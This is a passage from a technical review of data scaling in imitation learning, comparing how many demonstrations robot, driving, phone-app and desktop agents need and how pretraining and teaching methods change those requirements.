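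Evidence on whether data from a variety of robots helps is mixed. Shi and colleagues compared a policy pretrained on data from 22 types of robot with one pretrained on a single type, then trained both to control an arm that only the first dataset included. The first policy did slightly better with 125 demonstrations per task, the two did equally well with 250, and the second did better with more. The two datasets also differ in quality and content, so the comparison shows that a policy can do without pretraining data from many types of robot, but it doesn't show that such data has no value. The *π0.5* experiments suggest that variety does help, because performance fell significantly when the team removed the data from other robots.

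Most studies do not separate variety from quantity this carefully. *Physical AI* notes that controlled experiments on robot data are still rare, and calls for experiments that change variety and quantity independently while keeping the training procedure the same.

### Driving

A driving policy also has to carry out a few familiar maneuvers in many different conditions. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on 16 to 8,192 hours of human driving and tested them in regions absent from the training data. They kept the mixture of roads, weather and daylight constant as the datasets grew, so the study measures the combined effect of quantity and variety.

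Their results are a reason for caution about forecasts like the one for 1,191 pairs. They fitted a power law with a floor to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, and used it to predict how much data would reach the accuracy they had measured with 8,192 hours. The prediction was 4,793 hours, a little over half the true amount. That forecast extrapolated fourfold, while the forecast for the mouse task extrapolates 37-fold. The shortfall also depended on the network, since a larger one reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours.

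These figures measure how closely the predicted path matched the human driver's. When Naumann and colleagues let the policies drive in a simulator, the distance between failures stopped increasing after 256 hours of training data. They attribute this partly to compounding error, which additional data from ordinary driving does little to correct. The simulator test covered only two highway scenes with little traffic, so it may not have shown the benefit of the wider range of driving in the larger datasets.

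*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found the same split with up to 4 million demonstrations. The error in the predicted path fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.188, but safety and comfort scores in simulation rose quickly at first and then more slowly.

They also tested variety more directly, by changing the mixture while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations. For merging from a side road onto a main road, increasing the examples from 643 to 2,569 cut the error by about a quarter. For another rare maneuver, going from 4,972 to 21,836 examples cut the error by a third. Under the overall power law, quadrupling the entire dataset would reduce the average error by about 23%. A few thousand well-chosen demonstrations of a rare situation can therefore reduce the error there as much as millions of ordinary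 ones.

### Variety in how the expert moves

More variety can make demonstrations harder to learn from, even when it takes no extra effort to collect. People perform the same motion at different speeds, which can hinder a policy's learning much as the cautious script's corrections did in the peg task. When Shi and colleagues adjusted their demonstrations to a consistent speed for each situation, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as they had gained from 2.5 times the pretraining data.

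The shape of the path has a more complicated effect. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) used demonstrations that three people recorded on a real arm, with 100 at each of five levels of path variety. If all the paths are nearly identical, the policy has no examples of how to act from unusual starting positions. If the paths differ too much, they show conflicting actions for the same situation, and success falls. Larger datasets already include more starting positions, so they benefit less from varied paths and work better with consistent ones.

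## Broader instructions and unfamiliar apps

Instructions to software agents vary in detail. "Set the hours to 6" describes one action on the current screen. "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am" leaves the agent to find the clock app, open the right form, fill it in and recognise when it has finished. In *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) measured how much more data agents need for general instructions like the second, and how much more on top of that when the app is new to them.

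### The same screens with two kinds of instruction

Their dataset, AndroidControl, contains 15,283 human demonstrations of everyday tasks in 833 Android apps. Twenty annotators took a year to record the demonstrations, which average 5.5 steps. The annotators chose their own apps, wrote a general goal for each task, and typed a short instruction before every action. Each screen and action comes with both a general goal and a single-step instruction, so the team could change the instruction while keeping the behavior the same.

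The policy was PaLM 2S, a Google language model. It received the screen as a text list of buttons, fields and labels, along with its previous actions. In the single-step condition, it also received the general goal. Li and colleagues trained it on between 5 and 13,604 demonstrations using LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights to a model and trains only those.

They measured step accuracy, the share of recorded steps where the policy chose the annotator's action. For the in-domain test, they held out random demonstrations from the same collection. Three out-of-domain tests used apps, tasks or app categories absent from training. The table averages those three tests, which overlap so heavily that together they contain only 827 different demonstrations.

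| Training demonstrations | General goals, in-domain | General goals, out-of-domain | Single steps, in-domain | Single steps, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 25.7% | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| 100 | 43.3% | 42.3% | 58.6% | 62.1% |
| 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.0% | 72.3% | 70.5% |
| 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.8% | 81.9% | 75.8% |
| 13,604 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 83.2% | 77.5% |

With 100 demonstrations or fewer, the policy did about as well in unfamiliar apps as in familiar ones. By 10,000, it did worse in unfamiliar apps, by 12 points for general goals and 6 for single steps. Much of what the policy learned from the later demonstrations seems to have been specific to the apps they showed. Consistent with this, a larger set of LoRA weights, trained on all the data, raised in-domain accuracy on general goals from 65.5% to 70.8% but left out-of-domain accuracy at about 59%.

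General goals are harder partly because they leave out actions that people take for granted. Someone who asks an agent to download a file doesn't mention waiting for the download. When the correct action was to go back a screen, the policy chose it 94% of the time with a single-step instruction and 65% with only the general goal. Accuracy also fell from 90% to 71% for scrolling and from 68% to 39% for stopping at the end of the task, but only from 93% to 88% for clicking.

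The policy also did much better on general goals in Google's own apps (82.5%) than in other companies' apps (58.7%). Li and colleagues point to the quality of the screen descriptions, which are often poorer in less popular apps. But poor descriptions should also make single steps harder, and the difference on those was small (86.8% and 85.0%). PaLM 2S may have known more about Google's apps from pretraining, since it showed a similar pattern before any fine-tuning. This comparison used a sample of only 500 steps.

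### Extrapolating to 95%

Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. Li and colleagues extended these lines to estimate how many demonstrations would give 95% step accuracy. In-domain, they estimated 500,000 for single steps and 1 million for general goals. Out-of-domain, the estimates were 10 million and 60 million. (The paper's conclusion gives 1 million for in-domain single steps, but a line fitted to its published accuracies reaches 95% at about 470,000.)

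Completing a five-step task 95% of the time takes about 99% accuracy at each step, if errors are independent. The lines reach 99% on general goals at 2 million demonstrations in-domain and 150 million out-of-domain. The independence assumption roughly matches the measured results. The best policy got every step right in 21.3% of five-step tasks and 7.6% of six-step tasks. Its step accuracy on tasks of those lengths was between 64% and 71%, which would predict 11–18% for five steps and 7–13% for six if errors were independent.

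The estimates depend much more on the shape of the curve. Take in-domain accuracy on general goals, which rose from 57.6% with 1,000 demonstrations to 69.6% with 10,000. A line in log N and a power law in the error rate can both pass through these two points:

$$\text{accuracy} = 69.6 + 12.0\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{N}{10{,}000}\right)$$

$$100 - \text{accuracy} = 30.4\left(\frac{N}{10{,}000}\right)^{-0.144}$$

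The line reaches 95% at about 1.3 million demonstrations, and the power law reaches it at about 2.7 billion. For 99%, the line gives 2.8 million and the power law gives 180 trillion. The line passes 100% at 3.4 million.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other conditions, with a target of 95% step accuracy.

| Condition | Estimate by Li and colleagues | Line through 1,000 and 10,000 | Power law through the same points |
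|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, in-domain | 500,000 | 230,000 | 11 million |
| General goals, in-domain | 1 million | 1.3 million | 2.7 billion |
| Single steps, out-of-domain | 10 million | 45 million | 1 trillion |
| General goals, out-of-domain | 60 million | 2.8 billion | About 10^18 |

The out-of-domain forecast depends on the choice of data points as well as the choice of curve. Accuracy on general goals rose by about 11 points for each tenfold increase in data up to 1,000 demonstrations, but by only 7 points from 1,000 to 10,000. The published estimate of 60 million comes from a line fitted to all the dataset sizes, and the fast early gains make that line steeper. The line fits well, with an R² of 0.986, but misses the later slowdown, which matters most for the forecast.

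Li and colleagues also changed the method as the dataset grew, using the larger set of LoRA weights only with 1,000 demonstrations or more. With the smaller set, a line through the in-domain results for general goals at the same two dataset sizes reaches 95% at 8 million demonstrations instead of 1.3 million.

### What would decide between the curves

The largest AndroidControl run does not show whether the line or the power law fits better. With 13,604 demonstrations, the line predicts 71.2% accuracy on in-domain general goals and the power law predicts 70.9%. The measured accuracy was 70.8%, but a test of this size is uncertain by about two points either way, much more than the difference between the predictions.

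The smaller runs fit the line better than the power law. With 10 demonstrations, the policy scored 30.6%, while the line predicts 33.6% and the power law 17.5%. But a pretrained model starts with some ability, so a power law that counts only the new demonstrations is bound to fail when there are very few of them. The power law could still hold with more demonstrations.

A better guide is how much each tenfold increase in demonstrations reduces errors. Going from 10 demonstrations to 100 cut errors by 18%, from 100 to 1,000 by 25%, and from 1,000 to 10,000 by 28%. Under the power law, the next tenfold increase would again cut errors by 28%, bringing accuracy to 78.2% with 100,000 demonstrations. Under the line, it would cut them by 39%, bringing accuracy to 81.6%.

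So 100,000 demonstrations, about seven times the AndroidControl training set, could begin to distinguish the two. They would have to come from the same mixture of apps and tasks, with the model and training method unchanged. The predictions would differ by only 3.4 points, so the experiment would also need several training runs on different samples and a larger test set. With a million demonstrations, the gap would be 9 points (84.4% against 93.6%) and much easier to detect.

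### AndroidControl scores in 2025 and 2026

Later systems changed the model as well as the data, so their scores don't test the forecast directly. In *GUI-JEPA*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) collected published AndroidControl scores and trained two more policies. The highest score they list for general goals is 77.9%, from *ScaleTrack* (2025), which trains an agent to work out the previous action as well as predict the next one. The highest for single steps is 93.7%, from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model that reads screenshots. No system in their tables reaches 95% on either kind of instruction.

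| System | Demonstrations | General goals | Single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2S, Li and colleagues | 13,604 | 70.8% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tuned by Wang and colleagues | 4,000 | 70.9% | 91.0% |
| GUI-JEPA, a small policy that scores each possible action | 13,594 | 61.0% | 84.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B | Not listed | 74.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Not listed | 67.4% | 93.7% |
| *ScaleTrack* | Not listed | 77.9% | 86.6% |

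The first three rows are in-domain results. The others come from different test samples and scoring rules, so small differences between rows mean little.

Wang and colleagues do not list how many demonstrations the leading systems used, but their own tuned model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, allows a rough comparison with the 2024 results. It matched PaLM 2S on general goals with less than a third of the demonstrations. On single steps it reached 91.0% with 4,000 demonstrations, while a line fitted to the 2024 results predicts that this score would take roughly 160,000. The newer model was given the screenshot as well as the text, and before this tuning it had already scored 62.9% on general goals and 85.0% on single steps in another group's test. A forecast made for one model was therefore out of date within two years, at least for single steps, though performance on general goals has improved much less.

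Errors in the benchmark may explain some of the remaining shortfall. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is ambiguous, has several valid answers or is wrong. Step accuracy also counts a different route to the same goal as wrong. If one step in ten offered two equally common valid actions, even a perfect policy would score 95%. If the maximum possible score were any lower, the 95% target would be unreachable.

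Leung and colleagues corrected the benchmark by accepting a click anywhere on the correct element, as Li and colleagues had already done in 2024, and by reviewing the steps that three strong models had all failed. A language model proposed corrections for these steps, and people checked a sample. The score of Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the three models, rose from about 61% to 76.5%. This gain probably overstates the effect of the errors, because nobody reviewed the steps where a model had matched a wrong label. On the corrected version, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 75.3% after reinforcement learning on 2,400 selected samples.

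Agents with similar step accuracy can also differ widely in how often they finish a task. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) generated demonstrations by having a program click through apps and a language model then work out what task each click could belong to. With 1,000 of these demonstrations, which covered only 20 of AndroidControl's 833 apps, Qwen2-VL-7B reached 44.5% step accuracy on that benchmark's general goals. A competing method with 1,500 demonstrations reached 39.4%. On AndroidWorld, where the agent has to complete tasks in a working phone simulator, the success rates were 17.4% for *OS-Genesis* and 9.8% for the competing method.

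Success on AndroidWorld levelled off as Sun and colleagues added data. They attribute this to the capacity of the models they trained and to the limits of GPT-4o, which carried out the generated tasks. Training on the machine-made demonstrations gave more than 80% of the performance of training on 1,000 human demonstrations from AndroidControl.

### Learning curves for desktop and web agents

Research on desktop and web agents mostly uses tests that check the final result. OSWorld, the best known, has 369 tasks in real desktop applications. A script checks the files or settings at the end, so any valid way of completing the task counts. Success rates on these tests start far lower than step accuracy because one wrong step can ruin the attempt.

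*ANCHOR* (2026), which used machine-made demonstrations, and *OpenCUA* (2025), which used human ones, both report OSWorld results at several dataset sizes. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained an agent to use websites and tested it on 381 tasks from WebArena.

| Study | Model | Demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ANCHOR* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0, 300, 1,000 | 0.9%, 5.1%, 7.9% |
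| *OpenCUA* | Qwen2-VL | 7,000, 27,000 | 9.8%, 18.5% |
| *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* | Qwen3.5-9B | 285, 715, 1,430, 2,322 | 32.0%, 37.0%, 40.2%, 41.5% |

The web agent's gain per doubling of demonstrations shrinks from 3.8 points at first to 1.9 at the end. The last step is a difference of only about five tasks, so chance could account for much of the slowdown. The first 285 demonstrations hardly helped, since the model had scored 31.0% without them.

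Demonstrations from one operating system can help on another. OSWorld runs on Ubuntu, but 17,000 of the 27,000 demonstrations in *OpenCUA*'s largest mixture came from Windows and macOS. In *ANCHOR*, mixing Windows and Ubuntu data gave slightly worse results than Ubuntu data alone when the dataset was small, but better results when it was larger. An agent may need enough data to learn what the systems share and how they differ before the mixture helps.

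Other teams have scaled up the training that comes before the demonstrations. *UI-Oceanus* (2026) used up to 5 million machine-generated examples of how screens change after an action. With the same fine-tuning afterwards, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 52.7% for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 61.5% to 65.0% for one with 32 billion. The gains grew linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, with no sign of levelling off. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) tried a similar idea and gained 0.9 points on AndroidControl.

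In *Video2GUI* (2026), pretraining on 200 billion tokens raised accuracy at locating elements on high-resolution screens from about 41% to 56.9%. This skill is necessary for completing tasks but far from sufficient. In *OpenCUA*, the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-32B located elements about as well as a small model trained on demonstrations (46.5% against 45.7%), but it completed only 3.9% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 23.0% for the small model.

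### From thousands of demonstrations to millions of steps

A forecast from *OpenCUA*'s curve would have been badly wrong. A straight line through its two results, plotted against log N, reaches 86% success at about a billion demonstrations. In August 2026, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 86.2% on a corrected version of OSWorld. People score 72.4% on the original version, according to *SCALECUA* (2026). *Qwen-CUA* used a much larger model, with 397 billion parameters, and combined human demonstrations with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 tasks whose results a program could check.

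The earlier agents had room to improve without new demonstrations. One *OpenCUA* model completed 18.4% of OSWorld tasks in a single attempt, but 39.2% at least once when given 16 attempts at each. It could already do many of the tasks it usually failed, and reinforcement learning can make those successes more frequent.

However, reinforcement learning explains only part of Qwen-CUA's score. In the last round of training, it raised the average score on held-out tasks only from 0.734 to 0.770, so the model already had most of its ability after the supervised stage. The team had used models from earlier rounds to find weak areas, then collected new human demonstrations and attempts by stronger models in those areas.

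Machine-generated data has also made the quantities that Li and colleagues forecast attainable. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set of more than 4 million steps on desktops and websites, most of it before any reinforcement learning. That would make about 730,000 demonstrations of AndroidControl's average length. Human recordings remain much scarcer, a shortage that *CUA-Suite* (2026) calls a bottleneck. Its own dataset contains 55 hours of expert video, covering about 10,000 tasks in 87 professional applications.

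These agents still have difficulty with longer and less fully specified tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, where the agent may have to ask a simulated user for details missing from the request, Qwen-CUA completed 18.5% of tasks. A version with more than a trillion parameters, trained with the same recipe, completed 21.2%.

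## Teaching and pretraining that reduce the requirement

Qwen-CUA's developers collected new demonstrations where earlier versions of their model were weak. Choosing demonstrations this way can reduce the number needed, as can a better teacher or pretraining. How much the saving matters for harder tasks depends on how the learning curve changes. If the failure rate after N demonstrations is c + b × N^(−a), the curve can change in three ways. It can shift, so that each demonstration is worth several of the old ones while a and c stay the same. It can become steeper, which means a larger exponent a. Or the maximum success rate can rise, which means a lower floor c.

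Suppose the failure rate after N demonstrations is N^(−0.5) on an easier task and 0.08 + 4 × N^(−0.5) on a harder one. Success on the harder task can then never exceed 92%. The table shows how many demonstrations each task needs for 90% success.

| Change to the curve | Easier task | Harder task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40,000 | 400 |
| Shift: each demonstration counts as four | 25 | 10,000 | 400 |
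| Exponent raised from 0.5 to 1 | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Harder task's floor lowered from 8% to 4% | 100 | 4,400 | 44 |

The shift saves 30,000 demonstrations on the harder task, but that task still needs 400 times as many as the easier one. If the shift is equally large on both tasks, only the other two changes slow the growth. A shift that is larger on harder tasks also slows the growth, so an experiment has to measure the saving on several tasks. It also has to test several target success rates, because a shift and a steeper curve can't be distinguished at a single target.

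### Pretraining and better teachers in BabyAI

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues measured how much pretraining reduced the number of demonstrations needed on several BabyAI levels, though only for their 99% target. They first trained agents on one or two simpler levels, then counted the demonstrations needed on a new one. The figures are 99% intervals, in thousands of demonstrations.

| New level | From scratch | After GoToLocal | After GoToObjMaze | After both |
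|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoTo | 341–409 | 183–216 | 444–602 | 173–216 |
| PickupLoc | 204–241 | 71–89 | Not tested | Not tested |
| PutNextLocal | 245–323 | 188–231 | Not tested | Not tested |

Pretraining on GoToLocal, where the agent learns to pick out the named object in one room, nearly halved the number of demonstrations needed for GoTo. But pretraining on GoToObjMaze, where the agent learns to search all nine rooms, raised that number by about 40%. One possible reason is that GoToObjMaze contains only one object, so an agent can learn to ignore the instruction and then has to unlearn the habit.

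Going by the midpoints, pretraining on GoToLocal cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of 1.9 on GoTo, 2.8 on PickupLoc and 1.4 on PutNextLocal. The largest reduction was on the level that needed the fewest demonstrations without pretraining, so there is no sign here that pretraining slowed the growth with difficulty.

The team also compared the hand-written bot as a teacher with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, whose demonstrations had proved much easier to copy on the grey-box level. In a third, interactive version, training began with 1,024 bot demonstrations. The bot then demonstrated missions the learner had failed, adding 19% to the dataset, and the team trained a new agent from scratch and repeated the process. DAgger corrects the learner in the states it reached, whereas this method adds complete new demonstrations. The requirements are again in thousands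 of demonstrations.

| Level | Bot | Trained agent | Bot, on failed missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | 8.4–12.4 | 1.5–2.1 | 1.7–1.9 |
| GoToRedBall | 50–62 | 37–45 | 32–36 |
| GoToLocal | 149–193 | 74–82 | 93–107 |

Using a trained agent's demonstrations or the interactive method cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of nearly 6 on the easiest level and between 1.4 and 2.2 on the others. From the easiest level to GoToLocal, the requirement grew about 16-fold with ordinary bot demonstrations, 43-fold with the trained agent's and 56-fold with the interactive method. Hui and colleagues' later runs suggest that the bot's requirement on the easiest level was overestimated. If 5,000 demonstrations are enough there, the requirement with the bot grows at least 34-fold, and most of the difference in growth disappears. In either case, better teaching lowered the requirement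 on every level, but not by a larger factor on the harder ones.

The interactive count also leaves out the learner's own attempts. An agent that fails 2% of its missions has to try about 50 to find one failure. The last round on GoToLocal adds about 16,000 demonstrations, which at that rate would take some 800,000 attempts. Running that many takes little compute in a grid world, but no robot could do it.

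Changing the teacher can sometimes change the limit itself, as the more direct expert seemed to do in the peg task. In BabyAI, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that data requirements would have to fall at least a thousandfold before a human could do the teaching.

### What pretrained robot policies save

Robot studies test more than one success rate, so they show more about the shape of the curve. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) compares six pretrained policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with several suites of ten tasks. The closest comparison is between π0.5 and its predecessor π0, which have the same architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining. π0.5's developers added more varied robot data, web data and examples of breaking a task into subtasks. The Spatial suite contains short tasks with different object layouts, and each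 task in the Long suite chains several subtasks. The demonstration counts in the table are totals for all ten tasks in a suite.

| Demonstrations | π0, Spatial | π0.5, Spatial | π0, Long | π0.5, Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35.8% | 75.0% | 2.2% | 63.5% |
| 50 | 63.0% | 94.2% | 14.5% | 66.5% |
| 100 | Not tested | Not tested | 49.8% | 86.8% |
| All (432 Spatial, 379 Long) | 97.7% | 97.2% | 85.0% | 98.0% |

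On Spatial, the newer pretraining reduced the number of demonstrations needed without raising the ceiling. On Long, the two policies were still 13 points apart with all the data, which Chand and Villa Floran describe as a difference in ceiling. The gap could also mean that π0 needs roughly four times as many demonstrations to perform as well, since it did about as well with 379 as π0.5 did with 100. Only a larger dataset could show whether π0 eventually catches up.

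Interpolating between dataset sizes gives rough estimates of how many demonstrations the short tasks (Spatial) and long tasks (Long) require. For 63% success, π0 needs 50 demonstrations on Spatial and about 165 on Long, while π0.5 needs about 19 on Spatial and at most 25 on Long. For 85% success, π0 needs about 200 on Spatial and 379 on Long, while π0.5 needs about 36 and 91. The newer pretraining of π0.5 therefore reduced the growth from short to long tasks at the lower target, from 3.3-fold to at most 1.3-fold, but not at the higher target, where the growth was 1.9-fold for π0 and 2.5-fold for π0.5. Each figure rests on single training runs, and π0's estimate of 200 is interpolated across a wide gap between dataset sizes. *Sparse2Act* (2026) similarly reports that pretrained policies levelled off early on easier tasks but kept improving with more demonstrations on harder ones.

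More pretraining does not always reduce the number of demonstrations needed. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and N1.7 had more pretraining data than N1.5 and reportedly do better without any fine-tuning. But with 25 demonstrations on Spatial, N1.5 succeeded 44.8% of the time, N1.6 4.5% and N1.7 27.5%. N1.5 also led on two other suites of short tasks, though the newer models were slightly ahead on Long. With all the demonstrations, the three models were within a few points of each other on every suite where they were tested.

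The benefit of pretraining usually looks smaller with more demonstrations. In *Hi3R-VLA* (2026), pretraining on the DROID dataset raised success by 18.6 points with 5 demonstrations per task and by 6.5 points with 50. But a policy that already succeeds most of the time has less room to improve. Pretraining removed 29% of failures with 5 demonstrations and about 24% with 50. If failures follow a power law and pretraining acts like multiplying the number of demonstrations by a fixed factor, it removes the same share of failures at every dataset size. This would explain most of the apparent decline. Pretraining helped more than doubling the data from 5 to 10 demonstrations, since 5 with pretraining gave 54.3% success and 10 without it gave 50.8%.

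The benefit of robot pretraining can disappear with enough demonstrations. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a robot that moves chess pieces, compared π0.5 with a copy that had the same pretrained vision-language model but no robot pretraining. With 10,000 demonstrations, both followed the same course during training and reached 60% success. The study did not compare them on smaller datasets, where robot pretraining might have helped.

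The way a pretrained model is fine-tuned can also limit its success rate. In Cowling's experiments, where ACT eventually overtook π0.5, each doubling of the data multiplied ACT's odds of success by 3.9 and π0.5's by only 1.4. But Cowling had frozen π0.5's vision-language model and trained only the part that generates actions. When Chand and Villa Floran froze the vision-language model, π0.5's best success on Spatial fell from 97.2% to 74.0%, even with all the demonstrations. Cowling's π0.5 plateaued at a similar level, between 68% and 75%, so the frozen weights may have caused the plateau. Another possible cause is that Cowling trained for only 6,000 steps, while the developers' reference settings use 20,000 or more. An even more restricted version, which trained 0.07% of the weights, succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts.

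### Humanoid robots and five controllers

*LocoManiLab* varied the number of demonstrations for two pretrained policies, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, on a simulated humanoid. It paired each policy with five controllers, the software that turns a policy's commands into balanced whole-body movements. Going from 10 to 50 demonstrations per task raised GR00T N1.7's average success on single-skill tasks from 33.0% to 69.8%, but the gain depended heavily on the controller. With the SONIC controller, GR00T N1.7 did well with 10 demonstrations and barely improved with 50, while with two others it improved substantially, so the ranking of the controllers changed with the amount of data.

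The number of training updates rose with the amount of data, from 1,000 with 10 demonstrations per task to 5,000 with 50, so longer training may account for some of the gain. Too little training on the smallest datasets would make the curve look too steep. Cowling's study, which used the same number of updates for every dataset size, has the opposite bias.

These experiments include no policy without pretraining, so they can't show how many demonstrations pretraining saved. The benchmark's main comparison provides some indirect evidence. With about 50 demonstrations per task, Diffusion Policy, which had no robot pretraining, succeeded on 27.6% of single-skill trials and 1.8% of combined ones, while the pretrained π0.5 succeeded on 84.4% and 51.0%. The policies also differ in architecture and size, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

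### How the amount of pretraining changes the requirement

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) compares policies with the same architecture, with and without pretraining on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks. On five difficult simulated tasks absent from pretraining, the pretrained policy needed less than 30% of the demonstrations that a policy trained from scratch needed for similar performance. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, the pretrained policy did better with 15% of the demonstrations than a policy trained from scratch did with all of them.

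The team then repeated the pretraining with a quarter, half, and all of its own tasks, and with all of them plus public data. With only 15% of the new task's demonstrations, each increase in pretraining data improved the average share of the task completed. The team concludes that a smaller pretraining set might be enough when demonstrations of the new task are plentiful. The team compared partial completion because full successes were too rare to distinguish the policies.

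Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on the trade-off between pretraining size and number of demonstrations in *Open-HumanWAM*. They pretrained on 0, 500 or 5,000 hours of first-person video of people handling objects, with estimated hand movements. They then used 5, 10, 25 or 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 simulated tasks. All demonstrations had the same plain background, and tests used either that background or new backgrounds and table textures.

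With the familiar background and 10 demonstrations per task, success was 34.5% without pretraining, 44.2% after pretraining on 500 hours of video and 50.1% after 5,000 hours. Based on a power law fitted to the results without pretraining, matching the 5,000-hour result without pretraining would take about 1.8 times as many demonstrations. With new backgrounds, five demonstrations after 5,000 hours of pretraining gave a higher success rate than 50 without pretraining, so pretraining reduced the number needed at least tenfold.

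Here, pretraining slowed the growth in the number of demonstrations needed as difficulty increased, at least where difficulty meant unfamiliar surroundings. A likely reason is that the pretraining videos show thousands of places, while demonstrations recorded against one background contain almost no information about others, so more demonstrations of the same kind could not have supplied it.

The contrast is clearer in a second version of the network, which predicts future video before choosing its actions. With 50 demonstrations per task, pretraining made little difference when the background was familiar. Success was 87.9% without pretraining and between 87.4% and 89.0% after 100 to 50,000 hours of video. With new backgrounds, success rose from 29.2% without pretraining to 49.1% after 100 hours and 73.2% after 50,000.

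Ma and colleagues used more computation for larger video collections, so the hours alone may not explain all of these gains. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the number of training steps, the robot data and the new demonstrations fixed while increasing human video in four stages from 0 to 7,831 hours. Success on four real tasks rose at every stage.

The variety of tasks in the pretraining data matters as well as the number of hours. Ma and colleagues compared two ways of building up to the same 5,000-hour collection. One included all 2,288 tasks at every size, and the other began with 62 tasks in the first 100 hours and added more as it grew. Performance rose more steeply with the second, but mainly because it started lower. In the fitted lines, pretraining on the 62-task, 100-hour collection gave results about 8 points worse with new backgrounds than pretraining on 100 hours of all the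 tasks.

Pretraining on the wrong thing can fail to reduce the number of demonstrations needed, as with GoToObjMaze. *FlowScope* (2026) trained a surgical robot with half the usual demonstrations. After pretraining on how points in the scene move in three dimensions, the robot picked up its target in 52% of trials, as often as a policy trained from scratch on all the demonstrations. After pretraining on the robot's own motion data, it succeeded in 26% of trials, compared with 28% when trained on the same half without pretraining.

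The largest projects publish less about data requirements. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation data. The company reports that more pretraining predictably lowers the model's next-action prediction error after it is trained further on a given set of tasks. *EgoScale* (2026) finds a similar relation for human video, along with better performance on a real robot. Neither reports how many demonstrations are needed to reach a given success rate. Generalist AI also says that a later model, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration, but the announcement gives no success rate for that case.

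### Whether the data disappears or moves

Some pretrained policies need no demonstrations of a new task if the target success rate is low. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tested a policy on unfamiliar tasks without further training. On one robot, the success rate rose from 13.4% after pretraining on 300 hours of data to 31.1% after 30,000 hours. The policy therefore met a 30% target without new demonstrations, but with 100 times as much pretraining data.

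A fuller count adds a share of the pretraining to each task. If n is the number of new demonstrations, P the number used in pretraining and K the number of tasks that benefit, then

$$\text{demonstrations per task} = n + \frac{P}{K}$$

BabyAI's published requirements with pretraining count only the demonstrations for the new level. Suppose pretraining used just enough demonstrations to master GoToLocal (149,000 to 193,000). Adding those to GoTo's 183,000 to 216,000 gives 332,000 to 409,000, almost exactly what GoTo needs from scratch. Pretraining for GoTo alone would therefore save almost no demonstrations. But if the same pretraining serves GoTo, PickupLoc and PutNextLocal, the total for the three levels falls from about 880,000 to 660,000, a saving of 25%.

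Human video has to be used for many more tasks before it pays for itself. In tests with new backgrounds, Ma and colleagues got better results from 5,000 hours of video and 25 demonstrations per task than from 500 hours and 50 demonstrations per task. The extra 4,500 hours therefore replaced at least 1,250 demonstrations across the 50 tasks. Collecting those would take about 21 hours at a minute each, roughly the pace of Zhao and colleagues' operators. If an hour of video cost as much as an hour of teleoperation, the extra video would save money only after about 11,000 tasks. In practice, video costs much less because most of it came from the internet.

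Generalist AI trained the base model of *GEN-1* without any robot data, using data from devices that people wore while doing millions of activities. This removes the need for a large teleoperated dataset, but people still had to perform and record the activities.

Counting only new demonstrations also changes which tasks look hard. From scratch, GoTo clearly needs more data than PutNextLocal. After pretraining on GoToLocal, their intervals overlap (183,000–216,000 for GoTo and 188,000–231,000 for PutNextLocal), because GoTo has more in common with GoToLocal than PutNextLocal does. The number of new demonstrations therefore depends on a task's distance from the pretraining data as well as its difficulty.

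Pretraining also changes the ratios between tasks. From scratch, GoTo needs 1.7 times as many demonstrations as PickupLoc. After pretraining, it needs 2.5 times as many if only new demonstrations count, and 1.5 times as many if all the pretraining demonstrations are added to each level's total. With a very large pretraining set, adding them would make almost all tasks look equally demanding, because the shared demonstrations would make up most of each total.

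In *Teach and Grow*, Nie and colleagues propose a law for the new teaching alone. They suggest that the teacher's time per task falls as a power of the robot's reusable experience, toward a floor that may be above zero:

$$D_{\text{teach}}(X) = D_{\infty} + B\,X^{-\beta}$$

X counts only past experience that the robot can still retrieve and apply in a new scene, so a thousand recordings of the same grasp would add little. The proposed law is still a hypothesis. In a small pilot, Nie and colleagues added two learned skills to a library of six without changing the underlying models, and success on related tasks rose from 0 of 6 trials to 4 of 6. Testing the law would require measuring how long each new task takes to teach as the library grows.

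## What the curves predict about data-hungry learning

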